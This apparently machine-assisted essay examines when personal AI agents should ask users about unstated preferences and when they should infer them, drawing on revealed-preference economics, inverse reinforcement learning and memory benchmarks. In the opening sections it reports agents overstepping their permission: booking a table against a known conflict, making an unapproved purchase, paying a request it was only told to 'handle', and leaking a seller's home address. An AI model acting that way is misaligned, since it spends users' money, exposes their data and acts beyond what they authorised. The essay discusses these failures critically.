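# When Personal AI Agents Should Ask About Unstated Preferences and When They Should Infer Them

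## What does a request leave unstated, and what can an agent do about it?

A personal AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that acts for one person through that person's own accounts and tools. It books, buys, sends messages and moves appointments. People give it tasks in a sentence or two, leaving out most of what they would care about in the result. These omissions are their unstated preferences. The agent can try to infer them from what it already has about the user, or it can ask. Decision theory has long had tools for making that choice, and since the summer of 2026 millions of people have had software that makes it for them.

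One of those people is Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco. While travelling in New York in the autumn of 2026, she let her agent, made by the startup Instinct, handle her dinner reservations. "I went ahead and booked this," it told her about one restaurant. She had other plans that night, and the agent had that information. She then had to get the agent to cancel the table and ask the restaurant not to charge a no-show fee of $50 per person, she told the Wall Street Journal in a story that Mint carried. The restaurant agreed. Benning still estimates that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time.

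The agent could have avoided the mistake by looking at her plans. Asking "Are you free that evening?" would have taken up her time for an answer it already had. Asking "Shall I book this table?" would also have caught the mistake, but it would mean interrupting her for every table the agent gets right. The case therefore looks like a failure to infer, and perhaps also a missing check before a commitment, and these problems need different fixes.

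Instinct, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all market personal agents that are supposed to infer what users want from short requests. Instinct's agent takes instructions through iMessage or WhatsApp. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, it checks users into flights, finds tickets to sold-out concerts and arranges dinners with friends. Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched in September and passed 10 million downloads in little more than a month. It can fill out forms, negotiate and, as Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) puts it, "act on details that person only mentioned once". OpenAI opened its agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that they "get things done your way". SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises bots that finish jobs end to end and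 return only when something needs approval.

### Preferences, hard constraints and permission

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday," without saying whether they prefer an aisle or a window seat. Preferences come in degrees. Someone who prefers the window will often take the aisle if the fare is 30 euros lower, so a wrong guess makes the trip less pleasant but rarely ruins it.

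A request can also leave out a hard constraint, a requirement that makes the result unacceptable if the agent breaks it, whether or not the user stated it. For example, a parent might ask for a day's outing without mentioning that they have to be back by six to collect a child. A discount or a beautiful beach wouldn't make up for returning at half past seven. People probably leave such constraints out because they seem too obvious to mention. Food allergies are another example. One mother in the Wall Street Journal story had Muse organise her son's birthday party, and it took the guests' allergies into account when it looked for restaurants that could deliver.

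Benning's other plans were a hard constraint, at least if she could not be in both places, but a diary entry is not always one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts that a dot tried out by Casey Newton, a technology journalist, turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. That agent used the kind of information that Instinct's agent had apparently ignored. Yet plenty of people would move a meeting to go on the radio. An agent can tell from a diary that two events conflict, but not which one the user would give up.

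Permission is about whether an agent may take an action, such as spending the user's money or sending a message in the user's name. An agent can be right about what its user wants and still lack permission to do it. In OpenAI's example, a dot notices a price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". Hardly anyone would turn down the $300, so the dot is asking for permission rather than trying to find out what the user likes.

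The companies deal with permission mostly through settings. Users of dots can write Custom Rules that sort actions into those the agent performs alone, those that need approval and those it may never take, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). Muse checks with its user before sending an email or completing a purchase, but does what Meta regards as "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, as Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* explains. Such rules can fail: Benning's agent also made a purchase she says she never approved, and Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Even a rule that works perfectly leaves the other gaps, since a user who gives a dot standing permission to buy flights has not told it which flight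 to buy.

### When is a request underspecified?

A request with gaps is usually called "underspecified". *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its available context together do not single out one intended sequence of actions, so the agent has no sound basis for choosing among the several that fit. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation, and it pays. The instruction permits payment but does not support it over the alternatives, and She and colleagues class the payment as a misaligned action. The agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do with them.

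Underspecification is different from ambiguity, which is a property of language. A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. Whether a request is underspecified depends on what else the agent has to go on, so the same sentence can be underspecified for one agent and clear to another that has access to the user's calendar. A request can also become less underspecified as the agent learns about the user, even if the wording stays the same. Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*, a Hebrew-language profile of Instinct, says that a user booking a first holiday may have to spell out a budget, preferred flight times and the type of hotel they like, but that on later trips the agent can rely on what it has stored. Travel makes up about half the value of the transactions that go through Instinct.

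Taken literally, the definition covers too much, because almost any request fits several sequences of actions. For example, an agent can search two airlines' websites in either order and end with the same ticket, and users don't want to be asked which order to use. The differences that matter are between results the user would value differently. Identifying them requires some measure of how much the user cares which result they get, which a count of interpretations doesn't provide.

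### What the agent can do

Faced with a gap that does matter, an agent has roughly five options.

- It can infer silently, which means picking the likeliest reading and getting on with it. Meta's example is Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.
- It can assume and say so: "I took the window seat, tell me if you'd rather have the aisle." The message helps only if the user reads it while the choice can still be changed. "I went ahead and booked this" was a message of this sort, and it did save Benning from finding out about the table through a charge on her card.
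- It can ask before acting. A question put to the user to settle something the request left open is a clarifying question.
- It can take a reversible step first, such as drafting the email without sending it or holding a fare without paying. Digital Trends mentions a dot that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. The user then reacts to something concrete, and a wrong guess wastes only the agent's work.
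- It can decline to act, and either hand the matter back or leave it until more information turns up. This is the right course more often than the advertising suggests, but it has a price too, since fares rise and tables go.

An agent can combine these approaches. It might infer which seat the user wants, ask about the departure time and hold the fare while it waits for a reply.

All five presuppose that the agent notices there is something to decide, and some of the reported mistakes happened before that point. Two of the children invited to the birthday party had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, found his bank balances in his company's Slack after Grok Bot confused chat groups with similar names. Mac attributed the mistake to an ambiguous instruction that the agent handled badly. There is no sign in either case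 that the agent considered asking and decided against it. A better rule for when to ask would not have helped an agent that didn't notice there were two children or two chat groups.

The case for asking starts from the fact that these systems act. A chatbot that misunderstands produces a bad paragraph, which its user reads and throws away. An agent that misunderstands may have transferred money or sent an email before anyone looks, and She and colleagues stress that some of these effects are irreversible. The user, moreover, often can't see the assumption at all. Agents break a task into steps and, for convenience, don't spell most of them out. Against that, a question about the Lisbon flight takes perhaps ten seconds to answer, and the person who answers it usually knows things that no mailbox contains: that they slept badly all week, say, or that their employer is paying this time. (Tests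 of agents now draw this line as well, between inferable information, which the user's history settles, and ask-only information, which only the user can supply.)

The case for inferring is that people delegate tasks so they can stop thinking about them. Booking a flight involves a departure time, an airport, a seat, a bag, a fare class and a payment card, and an agent that asks about each leaves the user doing much the same work as filling in a web form. Jesse Levey, the founder of a health startup, wanted Muse to manage his three children's schedules, but when he began typing in a typical week, he realised that explaining it all would be too much trouble. Muse also keeps working after its user has closed the app, so a question that arises at two in the morning can stop the job until the user wakes up. Extra checks can also interrupt work that is going well. In a study by She and colleagues,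 a baseline language model judged whether each proposed action fit the user's intent. On WorkBench, a set of workplace tasks, it intervened in 31.2% of the runs in which the agent was completing its task successfully, and it misjudged 32.4% of the runs that had gone wrong. Their own checker, which looks for evidence in the request and the agent's history to support each action, lowered those figures to 13.0% and 18.7%, so interrupting less doesn't have to mean catching fewer mistakes.

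### Utility and belief

Both arguments are sound within their limits, but neither is enough to determine what an agent should do about a particular flight. That depends on how bad a wrong guess would be and how likely it is, and decision theory has a term for each.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. Price affects it but doesn't determine it, so a cheap ticket may have low utility for someone who hates the departure time. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number wouldn't change which option is best, but the relative differences between the numbers show how much the user cares. If an aisle seat scores 71 and a window seat scores 70, the user barely cares and the agent can pick either. A plan that breaks a hard constraint gets a utility so low that its other merits can't make up for it. Permission is harder to represent as utility, because a user can like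 the result of an action and still object to the action itself.

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the different things its user might want. For example, it might think there is a 70% chance that the user wants a window seat and a 30% chance that they want an aisle seat. Evidence, such as an old booking or an answer to a question, changes these probabilities. The belief before the new evidence is called the prior, and the belief after it is called the posterior. We can use these probabilities to work out what a sensible agent would do with the information it has, and compare a real agent with that, without assuming that a language model stores them internally.

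Uncertainty and stakes are easy to confuse. An agent can be very unsure about something that hardly matters, like the aisle seat above, and nearly sure about something where a mistake would be disastrous. Its level of certainty alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to ask.

### The flight to Lisbon

The request to book a flight to Lisbon on Thursday can serve as a worked example. Two flights fit it. One leaves at 06:10 and costs 90 euros, the other leaves at 11:30 and costs 150 euros. The agent can see all of that. It can't see whether it is working for someone who cares most about price or someone who cares most about sleep, and the two would value the flights like this:

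| | 06:10 flight, 90 euros | 11:30 flight, 150 euros |
|---|---:|---:|
| User who cares most about price | 100 | 60 |
| User who cares most about sleep | 20 | 100 |

The figures are invented, and real users don't come in two types, but the table illustrates how one mistake can be worse than the other. The price-minded user on the late flight only pays more than they wanted to, while the sleeper on the early flight has to get up in the middle of the night to save money they would gladly have spent.

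The numbers in the table rest on three assumptions. First, they already include the fares, so subtracting the 90 and 150 euros would count them twice. Second, they put both kinds of user on one scale, as if a perfect flight were worth the same to both. An agent that doesn't know which kind of user it is serving needs a common scale to compare the harms of the two possible mistakes, but the request doesn't specify one. Third, both users would accept either flight. If the user had to be in Lisbon for a lunch meeting, the 11:30 flight would break a hard constraint, and their feelings about early mornings would no longer matter.

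## How much do past choices reveal about what a person wants?

An agent choosing between the 06:10 and the 11:30 flight to Lisbon can usually find receipts from the user's past flights in their mailbox. If they show two early departures, the obvious guess is that the user cares more about price than about sleep. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference, and one the person reports when asked a stated preference. They have traditionally trusted choices more, partly because of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay.

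Revealed preference theory dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to derive the laws of consumer demand from purchases alone. He did so because, according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), most economists of the time thought nobody could measure utility, which made it seem a weak foundation for a science. Anyone can record prices and purchases, however.

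### What consistent purchases prove

Samuelson's central assumption, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B never buys B when they could have afforded A.

Suppose that on Monday a coffee costs 2 euros and a pastry 1 euro. A shopper buys four coffees and two pastries for 10 euros, although two coffees and four pastries would have cost only 8. On Tuesday a coffee costs 1 euro and a pastry 2 euros. The shopper buys two coffees and four pastries, again for 10 euros, although Monday's basket would have cost only 8. These purchases break the axiom. Indifference between the baskets can't explain them if the shopper would rather have more than less. On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket plus another coffee for the same 10 euros, so they must have strictly preferred Monday's basket. By the same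 reasoning, on Tuesday they must have strictly preferred Tuesday's.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as a visit on Monday from colleagues who drink a lot of coffee. The axiom assumes that one person with fixed tastes made both purchases, and an agent reading receipts has to assume the same unless it learns otherwise.

The weak axiom compares baskets only two at a time, so it misses some inconsistent choices. A traveller might choose hotel A over B in March, B over C in May and C over A in July. They would never have reversed a choice between the same two hotels, yet no ranking of all three would fit their choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker fixed this with the strong axiom, which rules out loops of any length. Beck notes that this addition gave the theory built on choices the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had wanted to get rid of.

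Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to the kind of record an agent might have, a finite list of purchases with their prices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives the modern version. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. A cycle is a chain of baskets, each revealed preferred to the next, that leads back to the first. If no cycle in the list contains a strict preference, there is a continuous, increasing utility function that ranks every basket the person bought at least as high as any other basket that cost no more at the time. If a cycle does contain a strict preference, no increasing utility function can rank the baskets this way.

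The theorem comes with a practical test. Look for a utility number u for each purchase and a positive number λ, which works as the value of an extra euro on that day, such that for every pair of purchases s and t:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − amount spent at t)

For the coffee shopper, this requires u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday) and u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday). Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2λ(Monday) − 2λ(Tuesday), which is impossible if both λs are positive. A computer can easily check a long list of purchases. When suitable numbers exist, they also give a formula for the utility of any other basket.

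The theorem only lets us treat a consistent shopper as if they were maximising some utility function. It doesn't follow that they were, or that the function we found is the only one that fits. A single recorded purchase passes the test automatically, for example, and many functions fit it. The theorem also depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, every possible list of purchases fits a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets.

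The theorem also fits people's behavior poorly, because a single careless click can create a loop. An agent that threw out a user's whole history over one odd booking would learn very little. The usual remedy is to assume that some choices are mistakes.

### Two early flights

The standard model of noisy choice, which economists call the logit model, gives better options a higher probability without making them certain. For a user of type θ choosing among several options, the probability of picking option a is

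P(a | θ) = exp(β × U(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(b, θ))

where U is utility and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. AI researchers know the same formula as Boltzmann or noisy rationality, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe it as the typical model in work on inferring what people want from what they do.

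With β = 0.05 and the utilities from the Lisbon table, the user who cares most about price takes the early flight with probability 0.88, and the user who cares most about sleep takes it with probability 0.02. A single choice between the two flights would therefore be almost enough to tell whether a user cares most about price or sleep.

Past trips are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose that on each of the last two, the early flight left at a more bearable hour and the saving was large, so the price type would take it with probability 0.8 and the sleep type with probability 0.4. (With the same β, that makes the early flight about 28 points better for the price type and 8 points worse for the sleep type.) The user took the early flight both times. To update its belief using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability that this type would have made those choices,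 then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Cares most about price | Cares most about sleep |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of two early flights | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Prior × probability | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Posterior | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The chance that the user is a sleeper has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. Booking the 06:10 to Lisbon now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, while booking the 11:30 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68, so the agent should book the 06:10.

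Now suppose that both were work trips and that only the early flights met the employer's fare cap. Either type of user would have taken them with probability 1, so the posterior stays at 0.5 and the agent learns nothing from the receipts about which type this user is. At even odds, the 06:10 has an expected utility of 60 and the 11:30 has 80, so the late flight is now the better booking. An agent that ignores the cap reasons from options the person didn't have, a mistake called choice set misspecification (*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, 2021).

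An agent will rarely be certain whether a cap dictated both trips, but even a modest chance of one can change which flight it should book. The early flight is the better booking only while the chance of a sleeper is below one in three. If the figures above otherwise apply, the chance of a sleeper passes one in three once the chance of a cap exceeds about 24%.

The inference is also sensitive to other assumptions. If the sleep type would have taken each early flight with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the posterior probability that the user is that type is 0.36, and the late flight is the better choice. The calculation also treats the two bookings as separate pieces of evidence. If the user made the second by pressing "book again", it adds almost nothing. After one early flight, the probability that the user is the sleep type is exactly one in three, which leaves the two flights tied.

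The agent can look up some of this. A company card on the receipt would suggest that an employer paid, and the travel policy may be in an old email. But it can't infer the answer from the two departure times, however carefully it applies Bayes' rule.

### What the chooser believed

The fare cap illustrates an old complaint about revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the theory as treating consistency as a property of choices alone, regardless of motive. Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent until we know what the person is trying to do. In a well-known example from 1993, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest likes apples but doesn't want to be rude, and taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one. Someone who saw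 only the choices would conclude that the guest prefers an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple.

Choices also depend on what people believe about their options. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will make bad predictions about what she will eat next. Textbook consumer theory avoids this problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about what they are buying, but real travellers don't. A user may have taken the early flight because they wrongly thought the later one was full, and the receipt wouldn't show that.

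Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Hausman argues that they were right to worry about testability but wrong to respond by trying to do without unobservable states of mind.

Some economists and philosophers hold that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern in someone's choices, so there is no separate preference that the pattern could misrepresent. Beck replies that predicting what someone would choose in a new situation can depend on having their beliefs right. This reply seems decisive for a personal agent, because its job is to apply old choices to new situations. The agent often knows things its user didn't know when they chose, and the user would presumably want it to use that knowledge.

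Describing the options in more detail can make seemingly inconsistent choices consistent. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a person who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An agent that recorded only a preference for coffee over tea would bring her the wrong drink before a meeting. "Tea before an important meeting, coffee on a relaxed day" fits both choices. But the detail has no natural limit, and with enough of it every choice becomes unique, so a description that fits all her past choices can't be used to predict future ones. The agent has to decide which circumstances matter, and it can't determine that from the choices alone.

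### When people choose what they don't want

So far we have assumed that the user chose sensibly, given their beliefs and the available options. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. They start with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might infer that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, but the guest may wish they had stopped eating. If the bowl had held salad, the same inference would probably have been fine.

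Their model concerns people scrolling through an online platform, and it gives each user two selves. The long-run self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it stays interested, and after every item there is a probability q that it does. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self is simpler. With probability p an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. A session therefore lasts until the long-run self has had enough, plus however long the impulsive self then drags it out:

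Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away from the platform altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| | Session length | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| q = 0.5, p = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| q = 0.5, p = 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| q = 2/3, p = 0 | 3 | 3 |

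Making the items more compulsive, by raising p from 0 to 0.5, lengthens the session from two items to three and halves the user's utility. Making them interesting for longer, by raising q to two thirds, also lengthens the session to three items, but raises utility to 3. Someone who sees only the session length can't tell these two changes apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform changes only p, sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them. If p rises any further, the user quits, so a company would see its engagement figures rise until the user leaves.

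The platform in this model tries to make its users happy and fails only because it assumes that what they do is what they want. A well-meaning personal agent could make the same mistake. If someone has ordered fried chicken at midnight twelve times, the agent might assume they want it again and place the next order before they ask.

These results are theoretical, with no user data behind them, and the model assumes that the long-run self's preferences are the ones that count. People sometimes do want what they choose on impulse. Still, the model offers a useful hint about which choices to trust, because the long-run self decides whether to visit the platform at all, while the impulsive self affects choices only once the session is under way. By analogy, a flight that someone booked three weeks ahead is probably better evidence of what they want than something they bought on their phone at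 midnight.

### Can behaviour separate wants from mistakes?

An agent that sides with its user's long-run self is judging that some of the user's choices are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the agent can't avoid such judgements, however long it observes the user.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out someone's goals from their actions. It models a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Even an observer who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward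 function from behaviour alone, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

A user who always books the cheapest flight may want to save money and be good at it. They might instead want to spend as much as possible but mistakenly choose the worst option for that goal every time. Or they might have no preference and book cheap flights out of habit. All three explanations predict the same bookings, however many an agent observes, but an agent trying to help would act quite differently depending on which it believed.

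Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour, the Occam's razor of their paper's title, does not rule out the absurd accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The absurd accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic one has to describe many human biases. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds hardly any length, so an account and its exact opposite are about equally simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

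They conclude that inferring what someone wants from their behavior also requires normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or how they go wrong that we can't get from observation alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them. If a friend sets three alarms and still misses a flight, most people would assume the friend wanted to catch it.

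Hong and colleagues found that when an agent's model of human error is slightly off, its conclusions about what the user wants can be either slightly off or very wrong. They first constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the agent's model by as little as you like, but whose goals the agent gets badly wrong. The example is rather contrived, since the person has to depart from the model in exactly the actions the agent happens to observe.

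Their second result is more hopeful. Suppose that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. That is the intuition behind a mathematical condition called strong log-concavity, with a constant c for how strongly it holds. Under this condition

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

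where the model's error is the divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the ones the agent assumed, averaged over the situations the person meets. If the agent halves that error, it halves the bound. Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds and in a game called Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and recordings of real players, and small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred goals. They also found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

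This answers a different question from Armstrong and Mindermann's, because Hong and colleagues assume that an observer with the right model of the person could identify the reward. Inference from behaviour is impossible without some account of how people err, but a roughly correct account makes the inference roughly correct. Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have written about each other's mistakes, so an agent built on one probably has a fair number of the ordinary assumptions about how people err.

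*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that when the aim is to imitate someone, the inferred preferences needn't be their true ones, so long as they help with the imitation. Imitation is enough for an agent rebooking a user's usual hotel, but not for one planning the user's first trip with a baby, because there is no earlier trip with a baby to imitate.

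### What agents do with a stored history

A personal agent's records are mostly text, such as old conversations, orders and corrections. Many current systems store pieces of this text and look them up when a new request comes in. The agent then has to work out which pieces still apply. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried storing conclusions about the user instead.

Their system writes short records with four fields. The claim is a statement about the user. The evidence field lists the observations behind the claim, so that the agent can tell a habit from a single purchase. The scope defines where the claim applies, and the status shows whether it is still active, has been replaced by a newer preference, or has been withdrawn from use at the user's request. A record for the Lisbon traveller might have "books early flights" as the claim, two receipts as the evidence and "work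 trips under a fare cap" as the scope, so an agent could tell that it doesn't apply to a holiday. Lu and colleagues justify the design with Bayes' rule, but the system computes no probabilities. A fairly small language model, trained for the purpose, reads the history and the new request, then writes the records relevant to that request. A larger model, which they left unchanged, then answers or acts.

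They tested it with two of these larger models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions whose right answer depends on a user's history. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, in which the user's preferences are implicit in past dialogues and behaviour logs. The agents tried each VitaBench task four times, and the table gives the share they got right all four times.

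| | Questions, Qwen | Questions, DeepSeek | Tasks, Qwen | Tasks, DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Best rival memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Entire history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| Correct profile of the user | – | – | 11.9% | 15.7% |

HabitusMem beats the other memory systems, and on the tasks it does slightly better than handing the agent the entire history. But the bottom row is the striking one. Even with a correct profile of the user's preferences, the agents got fewer than one task in six right every time. Much of the trouble must lie in carrying out the task, or in exact details that a general profile leaves out, such as a product variant or an address. (A language model played the user and marked the results, so the absolute figures deserve some caution.)

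It is less clear how much the evidence, scope and status fields themselves contribute. When Lu and colleagues trained a version that wrote plain bullet points without them, accuracy on the questions fell by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek. On the tasks, the plain version was more consistent, although its average score was a little lower. It got 17.3% of them right every time with Qwen and 13.6% with DeepSeek. Most of the gain on the questions came from training the writer to pick out what the current request needs.

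An agent can also have the right information in its memory and fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, July 2026) tested this with 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. Each preference appeared in conversation in three ways. The user stated it outright ("every spring I get hay fever"), mentioned it in passing while asking for help with an email, or only showed it through behaviour, for example by describing watery eyes on windy days and asking for tablets that wouldn't make them sleepy. Sixteen systems read these conversations, mixed in with unrelated ones, and then took two tests on each preference. The Know test was a plain question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test was a request that didn't mention the preference but where it should make a difference, such as planning a spring picnic. To pass the Act test, a system had to take the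 preference into account better than the same model did with no memory.

Most systems did well on the Know test when the user had stated the preference outright, but they often failed to act on preferences they could recall. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in view, acted on only about two thirds of them. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it read the full history and 54.6% when it used Mem0, a memory tool that condenses conversations into short facts. Thirteen of the sixteen systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the agents people use now. On the other hand, the study's histories were much tidier than a real mailbox, because each preference had only one relevant conversation and little to contradict it.

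Feng and colleagues then looked at the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test and failed the Act test. They gave the model the relevant conversation, and if that didn't help, they stated the preference outright ("This user has a pollen allergy"). In 30.7% of the cases the conversation was enough, which means that Mem0 had failed to retrieve it. In 53.0% the model needed the outright statement because it couldn't extract the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2% it failed to act on even the outright statement. For preferences that users had revealed only in passing, extraction failures made up 69.6% of the cases.

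The systems were worst at acting on health and medical preferences, followed by preferences about therapy and emotions, even though they recalled the therapy-related ones best. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to polish an email that mentions their peanut allergy. The agent stores the allergy correctly, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

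## How reliable are people's own statements of what they want?

Past bookings can't show how someone would choose among options they have never had. Economists have the same problem with things nobody can buy. When an oil spill kills fish, the fishing fleet's loss is roughly the missing catch times the market price. Many people who will never visit that coast would also give something up to keep it clean, but they make no purchases that show how much. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, call this passive-use value and find no "behavioral trails" from which to estimate it. Companies have similar trouble with products they haven't launched, and in all these cases the remaining option is to ask people.

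Large sums of money can depend on what people say they want. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, one estimate valued the lost recreation at $4 million. A survey for the state estimated that Americans would be willing to pay about $3 billion in total to avoid a similar spill. Carson (2012), one of the economists behind the survey, writes in *Contingent Valuation* that Exxon settled for roughly that sum after seeing the results, with about $2 billion of it for response and restoration.

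### Two ways to ask

That survey used contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something. Interviewers first describe a problem, such as the risk of another spill, and a plan to prevent it. They explain how everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead, usually through a tax. Then they ask, "This programme would add a single payment of $50 to your household's taxes. Would you vote for it or against it?" The amount varies at random between households. Afterwards the interviewers ask why people voted as they did and whether they believed the description. The Exxon Valdez questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps and photographs.

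If 70% of households vote yes at $20, 50% at $50 and 30% at $100, then about 20% would pay $20 but not $50, another 20% $50 but not $100, and 30% at least $100. Counting each group at the lowest amount that fits its votes gives an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = $44 per household. For 100 million households the total is $4.4 billion, and an error of just $1 in the average changes it by $100 million.

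A discrete choice experiment is better suited to things that vary in several ways. The researcher picks some attributes, gives each a few possible values, and combines them into options. Each person then answers a series of questions such as "Which would you book: a flight at 06:10 for 90 euros, a flight at 11:30 for 150 euros, or neither?" The researcher fits utilities to the choices, often with the logit model, and uses them to calculate what people would pay. If leaving later adds 70 points of utility and each extra euro subtracts one, the person would pay up to 70 euros more for the later flight, so the 60-euro difference in price is worth it.

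Answering a survey question about preferences is still making a choice, so the distinction between stated and revealed preferences is less sharp than it sounds. Carson and Czajkowski's *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation* defines revealed preferences as those shown by choices in actual markets and stated preferences as those shown by choices in surveys.

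### How much do people overstate?

People tend to overstate their willingness to pay in surveys because they don't actually have to pay. Arrow and colleagues describe a study of two Montana rivers in which one group said whether they would give money to keep the water flowing and another group could actually give it. More people offered money when the offer was hypothetical, but the amounts offered were similar in both groups. In that study, at least, people were worse at predicting whether they would give than how much they would give.

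Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 83 comparisons between what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The comparisons came from 28 studies that had used the same method to get both figures. On average, the stated amount was 2.60 times the actual one, in line with a 2001 meta-analysis by List and Gallet. But a few extreme cases, including a ratio of 25, raised that average, and the median was only 1.35. The gap was also larger for larger sums. Their model predicts almost no bias when people say $10, but it predicts that people who say $32.50 would actually pay about half that.

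For ordinary consumer goods, the gap looks smaller still. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21% across 115 comparisons, and by more for expensive and specialised products. They also found that asking people directly was about 10 percentage points more accurate than inferring the amount from choice experiments, although many marketing textbooks recommend choice experiments instead.

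Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose than when they named a figure, which seems to contradict Schmidt and Bijmolt's finding that direct questions produce less bias. But the two reviews classify the methods differently. Murphy and colleagues count "Would you pay $20 for this?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Perhaps yes-or-no questions at a stated price produce little bias, and so make whichever category includes them look less biased.

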